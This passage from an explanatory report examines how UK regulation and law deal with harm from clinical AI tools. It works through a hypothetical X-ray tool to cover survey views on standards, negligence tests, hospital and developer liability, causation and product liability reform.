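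Yet most respondents in every group thought the framework insufficient on safety and performance standards (58% to 81%) and on clinical evidence (57% to 65%). Only 20% of industry respondents thought the existing clinical evidence requirements sufficient.

Companies may find the rules both restrictive and insufficient because the rules are vague. The makers of the X-ray tool, for example, might spend months preparing documents for an Approved Body without ever learning whether 200 cases of collapsed lung were enough. But the question did not ask what was wrong with the standards, so respondents could have wanted stricter rules, clearer rules or simply different ones.

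The call for evidence did not ask directly whether Britain needs a development standard. In written answers, some respondents requested clearer guidance on classification and safety standards, and industry organisations also warned about overregulation. In most groups, between 54% and 59% wanted significant reform without a complete overhaul. Among patients and the public, 34% wanted significant reform and 35% wanted an overhaul.

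The responses are good evidence that dissatisfaction extends well beyond one interest group, but weak evidence of how common it is. They can't show whether the current rules have harmed patients.

### Who answers for a harmful error

Suppose the X-ray tool misses a collapsed lung, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient is badly hurt. If the patient sues in England, the claim will probably be against the hospital. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS there, expects such claims to be far more likely against the NHS organisation than the developer. It published guidance on AI in September 2026 and confirmed that its existing schemes cover care that involves AI.

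The main legal test for clinicians, from the Bolam case, is that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. NHS Resolution thinks both cases still apply, but notes that no court has yet clarified how they apply when a clinician uses AI. It suggests that disputes may depend on whether the clinician relied on the tool appropriately, used it in line with guidance and training, and took its known limitations into account.

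The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar view in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, published on 7 July 2026. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with most harm caused by AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement covers England and Wales and is not legally binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes.

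Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the Taskforce's statement to clinical negligence. A court would hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done, and would also consider any regulatory guidelines. The Taskforce thinks a radiologist could be negligent for not using an AI system if the system is effective at finding cancer and there is no logical reason to avoid it.

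Radiologists are in a difficult position if nobody has agreed what counts as an effective system. Someone could fault a radiologist for ignoring an X-ray tool said to find 90% of collapsed lungs, or for relying on it when its maker had tested it at only one hospital. The radiologist could look to colleagues for support, but they would know little more about the maker's test.

#### The hospital and the maker

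NHS trusts have a non-delegable duty of care, so they remain responsible for a patient's care even when somebody else provides part of it. Clyde & Co therefore thinks a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that an AI tool was defective. But the duty only requires the trust to ensure that reasonable care is taken. If a radiologist reasonably relied on a wrong answer from the tool, the trust could argue that nobody was negligent and the claim should fail.

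The missing standard matters most if the patient then sues the maker, because the court would have to decide what a reasonable developer does. The patient's expert might cite the FDA's suggestion of at least three sites, and the maker's expert could answer that it comes from an American draft. The maker could add that a quarter of the FDA summaries that gave a number of sites reported two or fewer. Common practice wouldn't settle whether the maker was careful, but it would help the defence.

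A settled standard would make patients' negligence claims against device makers more predictable. A patient would have strong evidence of carelessness if the maker had ignored the standard, while a maker that had followed it would have a good defence. Voluntary standards might already help in this way. NHS Resolution's advice on monitoring mentions BS 30440, the British standard for healthcare AI, so a hospital that asked for certification could cite that as evidence of care.

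#### Proving that the error caused the harm

A standard would not solve the problem of proving causation. The patient would still have to show a more than 50% chance that careful conduct would have prevented the harm.

Suppose the tool's true sensitivity was 80%, and a careful company would have discovered this and sold a version with 90%. Out of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, the tool would miss 200 and the better version 100. If the better version missed only patients whom the original also missed, it would have caught half of the 200. Each of the 200 could then show only a 50% chance that the better version would have flagged them, and they need to show more than 50%. All of their claims could fail, even though about 100 of them would have been flagged if the company had been careful.

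Better evidence about the individual might avoid this result. If the hospital kept the X-ray, experts could run a better model on it. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which version of a tool was in use at a given time and why clinicians followed or overrode it, which would help with this kind of reconstruction. Under the "material contribution" approach, a patient may succeed by showing that the negligence contributed to the damage. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts couldn't apply this approach to AI, but it is uncertain how far that would help somebody whose only complaint is a missed flag.

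#### Product liability and contracts

Product liability normally offers an easier route, because a claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, not that the manufacturer was careless. But the Consumer Protection Act 1987 fits software badly. Clyde & Co thinks an X-ray machine with AI inside it might count as a product under the Act, while a chatbot that a clinician consults might not. The X-ray tool runs on an ordinary hospital computer, so it could fall outside the Act, even though the same model would be covered if a manufacturer built it into a scanner.

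If the tool relied on another company's foundation model, suing that company would be harder still. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*, the Taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee.

For now, contracts largely determine whether the hospital can recover its losses. NHS Resolution advises NHS organisations to require suppliers to hold enough indemnity cover and to agree a clear way of recovering money after a claim. NHS guidance on AI scribes, quoted in the GP magazine Pulse, calls liability for such products "complex and largely uncharted". Depending on the group, 77% to 88% of respondents to the call for evidence thought the legal framework for liability was insufficient or incomplete, though these figures too depend on who chose to reply. The Commission recommended that contracts set out both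 parties' commitments and that patients have access to redress.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, is reviewing how product liability applies to software and AI. Medical Protection, which represents doctors in negligence claims, expected a public consultation in the second half of 2026. If Parliament extended the 1987 Act to software, a patient harmed by the X-ray tool would no longer have to prove that its makers were careless. The court would instead ask whether the tool was as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. It would still need a way to decide whether that means 80%, 90% or 95%.
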